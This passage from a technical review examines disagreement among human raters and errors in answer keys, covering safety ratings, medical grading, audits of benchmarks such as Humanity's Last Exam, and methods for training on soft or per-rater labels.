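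The specialists' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all cases, only the specialists called the conversation unsafe, and in 4% only the crowd did. This gap is more surprising because a crowd rater needed to answer yes to just one of 16 questions to count as finding a conversation unsafe. Majority voting, however, makes an unsafe label less likely, since a danger that only 40% of raters notice is left out of the crowd's label.

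Specialists are not always stricter. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* cites a study by Waseem in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even though both groups were trained. Specialists may notice risks that others overlook, but they may also know that an ugly word is harmless in context. Because they know the rules better, they are better judges of whether a reply breaks a company's policy, which is a different question from whether users would feel safe reading it. The DICES comparison has no independent evidence of harm, so it cannot show which side was right about the disputed conversations.

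### Overlapping differences and small groups

Groups of raters differ in many ways. If Black and white raters disagree, the cause could be race, but it could also be politics, age, region or how each group joined the platform. Researchers can adjust only for what they have recorded, and adjusting can hide part of the effect they want to measure. For example, if experiences of racism lead someone to believe that hate speech does harm, comparing people with the same beliefs will remove some of the effect of those experiences. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analyses 44,813 hate speech labels, comparing white raters with all others, and does not treat the differences it finds as stable properties of racial groups.

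Dividing raters more finely leaves very few in each group. The 104 raters in the smaller part of DICES fall into five racial groups, three age groups and two genders, or 30 combinations averaging fewer than four people each. Even before they are divided by age and gender, the 13 multiracial raters give only a rough estimate. If about half of them call a conversation unsafe, the 95% margin of error is 27 percentage points. In the 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, scores for the 23 non-binary raters had a standard deviation of at least 6 points across runs, compared with about half a point for men in the basic model.

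Merging small groups creates another problem. Homan and colleagues combined four Middle Eastern or North African raters, one who chose "other" and two who preferred not to answer into one group. They estimated that this group was 2.6 times as likely as white raters to give an answer other than "safe", and put the probability of a large difference at 89%. But these seven people have little in common except that their groups were small, so it is unclear whom the estimate describes. Having them rate more conversations would make the estimate more precise for those seven people, but would not make them more representative.

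## Checks of labels against expert panels, outcomes and published research

Comparing raters shows that they disagree, but not who is right. Unless a rater withdraws a label, showing that it is wrong requires evidence from outside the original raters, such as a biopsy, a patient's later health or a published measurement. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) points out that a pathologist and an AI system can both be wrong about a slide even when they agree.

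Conflicting labels on identical items can reveal errors in a data set. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, examined PolicyGuardBench, in which models judge whether a sequence of actions broke a written policy. Its stricter test set has 11,545 records, including 60 groups of records with identical text but conflicting labels. If each text has one right answer, at least 61 of these labels are wrong. The conflicts do not show which ones, so correcting them still requires outside evidence.

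### Retinal photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Doctors grade it from photographs of the retina on a five-point scale, from no disease to the most severe form. Earlier studies had found kappas of only 0.40 to 0.65 between graders. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, tested how much the labels depend on how a project settles such disagreements. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 photographs from 998 people. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus, which became the reference standard.

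By that standard, each specialist working alone found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, with very few false alarms. A majority vote of the three found 88.1%, and the specialists found the rest only through discussion. If three people each found 78% of cases and missed the others independently, a majority vote would find 87.6%. That is close to the actual result, so the specialists' misses look mostly like separate oversights.

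However, these figures exclude any lesion that all three specialists missed. They discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed, so such a lesion stayed in the reference standard as healthy tissue. Each specialist was also compared with a consensus they had helped to reach, which probably raised their score.

Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and a retina specialist looked for the reason whenever their majority grade differed from the consensus. Of the 193 differences, 36% came from missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), 20% from artefacts such as dust on the lens, and 16% from disagreement about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage.

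Discussion also changed the meaning of some grades. The specialists found the official scale unclear on whether a photograph with many haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease, so they agreed on more precise definitions. Afterwards, all three said they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice. A doctor whose grade differs from theirs may therefore have missed something, or may have reasonably applied the ordinary scale.

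The consensus labels made it easier to see that a model had improved. When Krause and colleagues gave their model sharper images, its AUC for detecting at least mild disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but by only about 1% against the specialists' majority vote. A likely reason is that sharper images help most with tiny lesions, which graders also tend to miss. If the model finds a lesion that the graders missed, its correct answer is scored as an error.

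### Biopsies and later outcomes

Doctors generally need three-dimensional images or a cross-sectional scan to diagnose swelling in the centre of the retina. Krause and colleagues had only flat photographs, so they used fatty deposits near the centre as a stand-in. Their panel could agree perfectly about the deposits and still be wrong about the swelling, because discussion could not recover information missing from the photographs.

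A biopsy adds new information because someone examines the tissue itself, but that person can also be wrong. In a 2015 study led by the physician Joann Elmore, 115 US pathologists each examined 60 breast biopsies from a pool of 240, for which a panel of three experts had agreed on diagnoses. The pathologists matched the panel on 96% of invasive cancers but on only 48% of cases of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. Their overall agreement was 75%. The researchers had deliberately included many cases of atypia, so agreement would have been higher with a typical mix of patients. According to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025), pathologists reach only moderate agreement on skin biopsies, although dermatologists treat their diagnoses as the gold standard.

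Biopsy results are also incomplete because doctors do not take biopsies from everyone. Suppose 1,000 patients have a scan and 100 of them have cancer. A radiologist finds 200 scans suspicious, including 80 from patients with cancer, and only those 200 patients have a biopsy. The other 20 cancers do not appear in the biopsy results, so the radiologist seems to have found every cancer.

Following all 1,000 patients for several years would reveal most of those 20. Follow-up also does not depend on how anyone read the original scan, which may be why one of the teams Högberg interviewed gave it more weight. But a cancer found in the fifth year may not have existed when the scan was taken, and early treatment can prevent a cancer that a correct label would have predicted. A panel can rule immediately, but only on what experts can see in the image. Its rulings suit a project that aims to match careful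 experts, but showing that a model detects disease better than they do requires a biopsy or follow-up.

### Skin conditions with no settled diagnosis

Doctors diagnose many skin conditions without a biopsy, so the best available reference may be the opinions of several dermatologists. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) compares a model with dermatologists on cases grouped by how far a panel of three had agreed. In one of its data sets, the model's top three predictions included the reference diagnosis in 82% of cases where the panel was unanimous and 63% of cases where all three members differed. On the same test, dermatologists scored 92% and 62%. Both may have done worse on the disputed cases because those cases were harder or because their reference diagnoses were less reliable, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish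 these explanations. The paper's percentages do not match its patient counts, so it is also unclear how common the disputed cases were.

David Stutz and colleagues, in *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth* (2025), proposed a way to account for this uncertainty when scoring a model. Each dermatologist had given a ranked list of possible conditions. The usual method merges the lists into one label and treats it as certain. Stutz and colleagues instead used the lists to estimate the probability of each condition. Because a few opinions leave those probabilities uncertain, they drew many plausible sets of probabilities, scored the model against each set and averaged the results.

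Suppose the dermatologists' lists make eczema 60% likely and psoriasis 40% likely. A model that answers "eczema" scores 1 if the label is eczema alone, but its expected score is 0.6 if those probabilities are right. Stutz and colleagues found substantial uncertainty in a large part of their data and concluded that the usual method had severely overestimated performance. Their approach accounts for this uncertainty, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the dermatologists share.

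### Answer keys before 2025

Audits have found errors in most of the well-known answer keys they have examined, even though many test questions have answers that anyone can look up or calculate. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and asked crowd workers to check them. They estimated that at least 6% of the labels in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were wrong. Aryo Gema and colleagues later had people recheck questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contained an error. Among the virology questions, the figure was 57%. Land and Bikel (2026) note in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that such errors can change how models rank.

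### Humanity's Last Exam

As models approached full marks on MMLU, test writers looked for questions that models could not answer. The best-known result is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI compiled from nearly 1,000 contributors. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the makers' own account, reports that contributors first tried each question on several leading models. A short-answer question went on to expert review only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one got it right. The makers did not expect the reviewers to verify each solution in full.

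This procedure raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 5% of which have wrong keys, and the models fail 20% of the sound questions. The models will almost never give the same wrong answer as a wrong key, so all 50 questions with wrong keys pass the filter, along with 190 of the 950 sound ones. Wrong keys then make up 21% of the 240 questions kept. With better models that fail only 5% of the sound questions, the share would be 51%.

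Even a low rate of initial mistakes could have given HLE many wrong answer keys. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. If the key was wrong in only 3% of attempts, and the models failed all of those, about 16% of the 13,000 would have had a wrong key before the experts saw them. This is a rough estimate, since contributors may have tried several versions of the same question. Prizes of up to $5,000 for the best questions also gave them a reason to keep trying. A contributor who had made an honest mistake would see the models fail and might conclude that the question was hard.

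FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, compared the answers to HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research. Its literature-search agent looked for evidence, and outside experts helped to assess it. They found that the research directly contradicted 29% of the answers. About half of the answers had support, and about a fifth depended on interpretation, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). For example, one question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have only ever made a few atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that geochemists do not count it among the Earth's noble gases.

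HLE's makers then ran their own review of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They estimated a rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam, based on a sample of 200 questions that students from leading US universities had worked through in full. The makers had already removed or revised questions like those that failed an earlier audit, so these figures describe a partly cleaned exam.

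Much of the gap between 29% and 18% seems to come from how each audit settled disputes. The makers got 18% by using several reviewers and letting the question's author reply. When they counted a question as disputed if a single expert objected, the figure rose to 25%. They argue that one objection is not enough, because sometimes only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper that confirmed an answer. Question authors may also have relied on unpublished experiments. But they have a reason to defend their answers, and readers cannot check unpublished results. A published finding is more independent evidence than the author's word, though it can also be wrong or out of date.

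In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted it up to eight times, and a team at the Chinese company Alibaba made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two groups of experts then independently proposed repairs for questions that seemed fixable, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain, often because the reviewers lacked the knowledge to check them.

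The share of wrong keys may be below 73%, because a revision may have changed only the explanation that accompanied a correct answer. More than half of the project's 19 categories of defect concern such explanations. An uncertain question may also be sound.

Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. This increase would be expected if the corrections were right, but it does not independently confirm them, because reviewers had seen the models' answers while deciding what to correct. Any tendency to side with the models would also have raised the scores.

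### The physics regrading

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues examined whether low scores on physics tests were due to the models' physics or to poor marking. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on four of the tests and sent a question to human reviewers only if the original grading system had rejected every answer the model gave. The model had one attempt at each question on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, and up to five on PHYBench and the physics part of HLE. Physics PhD students then decided whether the question or its answer key, the automatic grader, or the model was at fault.

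| Test | Questions run | Rejected and reviewed | Flawed question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

On the first three tests, which draw on existing exercises and exams, the model was at fault in 4 of the 152 reviewed cases, and the other 148 were caused by errors in the tests or their graders. In many of these, the key was right but the grader did not recognise a correct answer. For one question about the tension in a rope, the key was √6P/18 and the model answered P/(3√6). These are equal, but PHYBench's grader compares how expressions are written and gave the model no marks.

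Other questions contained internal errors. One asked how long an electron took to reach a detector without giving a distance or a speed. In an HLE question, the question writer derived the right formula but made an arithmetic error in the last line, so the key gave −√2 instead of 2 − √2. Anyone can confirm errors like these by working through the problem.

The figure of 148 out of 152 covers only rejected answers to physics questions. The reviewers found flaws in 57 of the 300 questions on the first three tests, or 19%. They did not check the questions on which the model's answer had been accepted, and some of those may also have wrong answer keys.

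The reviewers were not blind either, since they saw the model's answer and an AI's preliminary review before deciding. Such suggestions can sway people, as the experiment with GPT-4's themes showed. Two reviewers looked at 196 of the 250 cases from the four tests and gave the same verdict on 71% of them. In 89% of cases, they agreed on whether the model was at fault. Most of their disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grader.

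Ansari and colleagues report that correcting these problems raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the HLE physics questions from 47.3% to 78.7%. But they corrected this test by dropping the 86 flawed questions, all of which the model had failed in the run used to choose them. Dropping failed questions raises a score even if the questions are sound. A score of 47.3% is about 96 right answers out of 202, and 96 out of the remaining 116 would be 83%. The exclusions alone could therefore explain the whole increase.

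The same team's results on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, are stronger evidence. Experts reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not the model had failed them, and were told to outline their own approach before reading the answer key. They found flaws in 30 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. With the same automatic grader before and after these changes, the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Some repairs may have made a question easier by stating an assumption that solvers previously had to guess, but questions that required such a guess were not fair tests of physics.

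### Written rules as evidence

When a test asks models to apply a written rule, errors in the answer key can be found by checking it against the rule. Xiao and Cai checked nine such tests. In one, models work out how much tax a person owes. Under the tax form's instructions, people enter zero if a certain subtraction gives a negative result, but the program that produced the key kept the negative number. In one case, this error turned a bill of $703 into a refund of $387. Applying the instruction changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key.

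Some graders were also faulty. One grader for tax questions deleted the decimal point before reading a number, so it read a model's answer of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Correcting this, with the answer key and the models' answers unchanged, raised the share of accepted answers on 96 questions by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

A correct final answer can hide wrong working. In another tax test, a reference program had to count one exemption for the taxpayer and one for the taxpayer's father. It counted the father twice and left out the taxpayer, which still gave the right total of $4,000. An audit that compares only final answers would miss this error. The error could matter to someone who uses the program to train a model or to calculate other people's taxes.

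### Finding wrong keys from models' answers

Experts cannot recheck every question in every test, so researchers have looked for ways to find the suspicious ones automatically. Land and Bikel use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question from the same table of answers. The probability that model m gives the answer in the key for question i is

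P = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)))

Here θₘ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The floor cᵢ is the probability that a very weak model matches the key, for example by guessing, and the ceiling dᵢ is the probability that a very strong model does.

For a sound question, the probability that a model matches the key should rise with the model's ability. With four options, a floor of 0.25, a ceiling of 1, a difficulty of 0 and a sharpness of 2, a weak model with an ability of −1 matches the key 34% of the time and a strong one with an ability of 1 matches it 91% of the time. If the key is wrong, strong models should rarely match it. With a ceiling of 0 and the other values unchanged, the weak model matches it 22% of the time and the strong one 3%.

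Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and flag the question if the second version explains the answers better. This is more informative than counting how many models disagree with the key, because many models also disagree with a correct key when the question is hard, but most of those are weaker models.

The method was applied to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven tests, four of which contain judgements about which of several responses is best. It flagged 874 questions. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or too subjective to have one best answer, compared with 3% of the questions it did not flag. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, leaving out subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled.

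The method found only a little over half of the errors. A 3% error rate among the roughly 18,300 unflagged questions implies that it missed about 550, and an 81% rate among the flagged ones implies that it found about 710. Some of the errors came from older data sets whose labels nobody had rechecked.

The labels used to check the method were not independent of it. Land and Bikel could not have people review 20,000 questions, so they had GPT-5.4 combine the judgements of several strong models. Both the flags and the check therefore depend on the judgements of strong models. If strong models make the same mistake and weaker ones avoid it by guessing, the method will flag a correct key and the check may wrongly confirm the flag. Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious questions by hand and found that GPT-5.4 caught many real errors, but they treat a flag as a reason for review, not a correction.

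In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) replace the wrong options in a multiple-choice question with the names of unrelated cities, which should make the right answer obvious. If models still fail, a person checks the question. The flagged questions overlap with errors that experts had found in MMLU. But the method could easily miss a wrong answer key when the answer is plausible. If the key gives Saturn as the largest planet, a model choosing between Saturn and three cities will pick Saturn, and the question won't be flagged.

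### Which labels an audit checks

Many audits start with questions where a good model's answer differs from the key, because errors are easiest to find there. Wrong keys are therefore more common among the audited questions than in the whole test. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 100 have a wrong key. A strong model correctly answers 855 of the 900 questions with a sound key. On the other 100, it gives the right answer to 90 and the key's wrong answer to 10. The model's answer differs from the key on 135 questions, and an audit of these finds that 90, or two-thirds, have a wrong key, compared with 10% of the whole test. The audit misses the 10 wrong keys that match the model's answers.

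The error rate is 67% among the audited keys but 10% across the whole test. Dividing the 90 errors found by all 1,000 questions gives 9%, which is too low because nobody checked the questions on which the model and the key agreed. Correcting those 90 errors raises the model's score from 86.5% to 95.5%, which is higher than its true accuracy of 94.5% because it still gets credit for the 10 mistakes it shares with the key.

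*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) changes 106 entries in a test that originally had 1,082 questions about long documents. In one, the answer key gave the change in Amazon's allowance for returned goods as 60.3%, although the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, a change of −60.3%. The documents provide good evidence for individual corrections like this. But Zhang found the errors by looking at questions where one system's confident answer had been marked wrong, and says the error rate for the whole test is still unknown.

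When two sets of labels conflict, having experts check the cases where they disagree is a sound way to find out which set to trust. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues did this for MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which models calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes, in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025). A pipeline built around GPT-4 had produced the original labels, and Ye and colleagues had a newer model recalculate them without seeing the originals. Three physicians, who saw neither set of labels, then worked out scores for 50 cases drawn from those where the two sets differed most. The new labels matched the physicians' answers in 74% of these cases and the old ones in 20%.

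The 50 cases came from the worst disagreements, so the 80% error rate in the old labels does not apply to the full set of 1,047 test questions. For the full set, Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of the labels were wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. That estimate relies mainly on the models, and the physicians' answers show that the new labels also contain mistakes. Only one physician worked on each case, so the study did not measure how often physicians disagree with each other.

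To estimate how common errors are, auditors need a random sample that includes questions on which the model and the key agree. In the example with 1,000 questions, they could review all 135 disagreements and a random 100 of the 865 agreements, then multiply the number of errors found in those 100 by 8.65. On average they would find only about one error among the 100, with a fair chance of finding none, so they would need a much larger sample to estimate how many errors the model shares with the key.

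## Training experiments with disagreeing labels

When raters disagree about a comment for defensible reasons, there may be no wrong label to correct, but the project still has to decide what to train its model on. Researchers have compared training on the majority label, on the share of raters who chose each label, and on each rater's own labels.

### One comment and ten votes

Suppose six of ten raters call a comment toxic, and let q be a model's predicted probability that it is toxic. The cross-entropy loss is −ln q with the majority label and −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q) with the soft label.

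| Predicted probability of "toxic" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

The soft-label loss is lowest at 0.6 and rises steeply after that, because a confident prediction fits the four dissenting votes badly.

A model can also learn the 0.6 from single votes. According to Basile and colleagues, the easiest way to keep every label is to repeat the item once for each vote. The ten losses add up to −6 ln q − 4 ln(1 − q), which is ten times the soft-label loss, so both are lowest at q = 0.6. During training, each vote moves the model's score in proportion to the gap between the vote and the prediction. When the prediction is 0.6, the six "toxic" votes each pull the score up by 0.4 and the other four each pull it down by 0.6, so the pulls total 2.4 in each direction and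 cancel out.

A model can learn how raters split even when each comment has only one rater. If 600 of 1,000 similar comments are labelled "toxic", a model that cannot tell the comments apart will learn to predict "toxic" with a probability of 60%. If each comment instead had 25 raters, each with a 60% chance of choosing "toxic", majority voting would raise the learned probability to about 85%.

However, a large network can often tell similar items apart and may memorise the one label it sees for each. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each. They trained a network on one randomly drawn label per photograph. The soft-label loss on new photographs was 0.50 when they redrew the labels before every pass through the data and 0.67 when they kept the same labels for 50 passes, which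 is close to the 0.73 they got with majority labels.

### Training on soft labels

Putting the vote shares directly into the loss takes less computation than repeating each item once per vote. *Beauty in the Eye of AI* (2026), which models people's preferences among drawings of networks, turned 55,828 votes into 10,000 training examples in this way.

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of small classifier on majority labels and on soft labels. They measured accuracy against the majority label and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the amount by which a model's soft-label loss exceeds the lowest possible loss for the item. In the example above, a prediction of 0.9 has a KL divergence of 0.98 − 0.67 = 0.31.

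| Data | Average raters per item | Accuracy: majority labels | Accuracy: soft labels | KL: majority labels | KL: soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (inference) | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Ambiguous CIFAR-10H photographs | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

The abstract reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but the reduction was that large only on the photographs, and the average across the three datasets is 20%. Some reduction was expected because soft-label training minimises KL divergence. Accuracy is a fairer test. It clearly improved on ChaosNLI but did not change significantly on the other two datasets.

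Part of the benefit could come from discouraging overconfidence. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh therefore also tried label smoothing, which moves a little probability to the other options on every item, whether or not raters disagreed about it. This lowered the loss from 0.73 to 0.63, but real soft labels lowered it to 0.51. The model evidently benefits from information about which photographs are ambiguous and what people confuse them with. When only five votes per photograph were available, training on one vote per photograph, redrawn before every pass, worked slightly better than soft labels (0.56 against 0.59), though this comparison is based on only five training runs.

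Soft labels help most on ambiguous items. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the effect of soft labels from the effect of correcting the majority label. On a set of ambiguous images, soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy beyond the correction. The gain was smaller on MNIST, a set of mostly clear handwritten digits.

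### Predicting each rater

A soft label does not record who disagreed. If the same rater always objects to a certain phrase, that regularity disappears when the project merges the votes. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept it by giving a model a separate output for each rater:

1. A shared network, the language model BERT, turns the text into a list of 768 numbers.
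2. A small output layer for each rater turns those numbers into a prediction of that rater's label.
3. The loss adds up the errors only for raters who labelled the text. All of them adjust the shared network, but each adjusts only their own output layer.
4. For a new text, the model predicts every rater's label, and a majority vote of the predictions gives the final answer.

The experiment used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labelled for hate speech, with about three raters per post. Against the majority labels, the model had an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on those labels. It took 22 minutes to train, and the majority-label model took 20. Training a completely separate model for each rater took 158 minutes and scored only 53.5, probably because some raters had labelled too few posts.

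Sparse labels also limited the shared model. On Reddit comments labelled by 82 raters, it did better than a model trained on majority labels for only two of six emotions. After the researchers removed raters who had given 1,000 labels or fewer, it did better for four, but the two models' score ranges still largely overlapped.

Belay and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by grouping raters. They calculated kappa for each pair of raters on the items both had labelled, clustered raters who tended to agree, and took the majority label within each cluster. The model had one output per cluster, often three. Its average F1 score across 13 hate speech data sets was 73.9, compared with 61.2 for training on majority labels.

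The majority-label models for English and isiZulu probably failed to train, since they scored 47.4 and 21.0, about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. Without those two languages, the average gain falls from 12.7 points to 6.3. The isiZulu data also had only three raters, who labelled everything, so each "cluster" was a single rater. On the six hate speech data sets where clustering was possible, the average score was 72.1 with clusters and 71.5 with a separate output for each rater. Clustering therefore reduces the number of outputs without losing accuracy, but most of the improvement comes from not merging all the labels before training.

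### Choosing a jury

If a model can predict each rater's label, its user can also choose whose predictions count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, argue that the share of people who object to a comment is often less important than who they are and why they object. Their system works as follows:

1. It learns to predict the toxicity score, from 0 to 4, that a particular rater would give a comment. Its inputs are the text, the rater's identity number, and details such as race, gender and politics.
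2. The user describes a jury, for example twelve seats with six for women and six for men.
3. The system randomly picks raters who fit the description, predicts their scores and averages them.
4. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median result, along with how often the juries reached each verdict.

Suppose a comment counts as toxic if the jury's average score is above 1, and the predicted scores average 1.3 in one group and 0.8 in another. If each group has six seats, the jury's average is 1.05 and the comment counts as toxic. If the first group has four seats and the second has eight, the average falls to 0.97 and the comment no longer counts as toxic. The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict.

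Gordon and colleagues trained their model on 107,620 comments with five labels each, from a pool of 17,280 raters. On new comments, its predictions of individual scores were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction per comment. For the average score of ten raters, the error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard model. A version given raters' groups but not their identity numbers was off by 0.81 on individual scores, so most of the improvement on those scores came from learning about individuals. Orlikowski and colleagues likewise found that identity numbers predict labels much better than demographic details do.

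*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a model that matches or beats jury learning and trains about twice as fast. Its gains are clearest on conversations rated for safety. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) finds that combinations of demographic traits help explain labels, although single traits had not helped in earlier work. However, a detailed combination may simply identify one rater, as in the tests by Orlikowski and colleagues.

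Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 whose answers they could analyse gave non-white jurors 2.9 times their representation in the original data, and the new juries changed 14% of the classifications. The experiment had no standard for judging whether the changed classifications were better. A user who wants a particular verdict could also adjust the jury until the system produces it.

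### Measuring the distance between shares

Learning with Disagreements is a series of public competitions, held in 2021, 2023 and 2025, in which teams build models from unmerged labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, in which teams predicted both the share of raters choosing each label and individual raters' labels.

For two of the four data sets, the organisers scored predicted shares by Manhattan distance, the sum of their absolute differences from the observed shares. If 60% of raters call a comment toxic and a model predicts 80%, the distance is |0.6 − 0.8| + |0.4 − 0.2| = 0.4. A prediction of 100% would have a distance of 0.8. The distance can range from 0 to 2.

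On short online exchanges rated for irony, the best system had an average distance of 0.422, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that always predicted the most frequent distribution. Its predicted share of "ironic" labels was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Much of the remaining error may be unavoidable, since most exchanges had only about five raters. If 60% of all possible raters would call a reply ironic, a model that correctly predicted 60% would still have an average distance of 0.33 from the shares in panels of five. With one rater per item, a model that wrongly predicted 100% would have a smaller average distance (0.80) than one that correctly predicted 60% (0.96).

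The table shows the errors in predicting individual raters' labels. For irony and inference, the error is the share of wrong predictions. For the other two tasks, it is the average distance between the predicted score and the rater's score, as a fraction of the scale.

| Task | Raters | Always the most frequent label | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
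| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Inference (VariErr) | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The organisers suspect that the large number of raters made irony hard, but the sarcasm data had even more raters, with fewer labels from each, and the improvement there was larger. On the two tasks with four raters, the leading systems also used the raters' written explanations for their labels. Most projects don't collect these explanations.

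*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the report on the competition's previous edition, did not settle whether modelling individual raters was useful. In 2025, the three best systems overall predicted each rater's label first, then combined these predictions into the share of raters choosing each label. The second-placed team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025), predicted individual labels by showing a language model examples of each rater's earlier labels. The winning team found that such examples helped a great deal and that demographic details hardly helped, although another team got better results by using raters' nationality and ethnicity. Every rater in the test data had appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new raters.

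Language models can also state their uncertainty in words. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a label, a reason and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. In a second stage, the models earned a higher reward the closer their confidence came to the share of raters who had chosen that label. On posts rated for offensiveness, the average gap between confidence and share was 0.160 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3, compared with 0.196 after ordinary training on majority labels. (With two labels, this gap is half the Manhattan distance.) Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 83.6%.

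### When a better prediction scores worse

Plank (2022) observed in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that most papers proposing new ways to learn from disagreement still tested them against a single label per item. Such a test can favour a model whose predictions are further from the raters' actual split. Suppose 60% of raters call a comment toxic, so its single label is "toxic". A model that predicts 48% is marked wrong because its answer is "not toxic", and a model that predicts 95% is marked right, although the first prediction is 12 points from the raters' share and the second is 35 points away.

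In the study by Lu and colleagues, choosing a model only by its accuracy against the majority labels would have meant picking the one that was worse at estimating how people had voted. A simpler version of their method trained Qwen-3 to give reasons and confidence, without the reward for matching raters. This reduced the gap between the model's estimates and people's votes on offensive posts from 0.196 to 0.173, but accuracy fell from 81.7% to 80.4%.

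Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, avoid this by choosing the measure according to how well raters agreed. They tested models on 300 TikTok posts about a German state election. For questions with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.667, such as whether a post was political, they scored models against the majority label. For the others, they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted and observed shares, so lower is better. On whether a post was intolerant, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.17 and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 0.31. The two versions did about equally well on the questions that raters agreed on, so a test limited to those questions would have missed the difference.

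### Acting on a predicted split

Singh and colleagues argue that when raters legitimately disagree, the share of raters choosing each label is the ground truth, but their experiments cannot show when disagreement is legitimate. Suppose 40% of raters miss the sarcasm in "Well done, genius" and take it as praise. A model trained on all the raters' labels will learn to predict a 0.6 probability that the comment is unacceptable, just as it would if the 40% had noticed the sarcasm and found it acceptable. Predicting each rater's labels separately does not solve this, because a rater can make the same mistake consistently.

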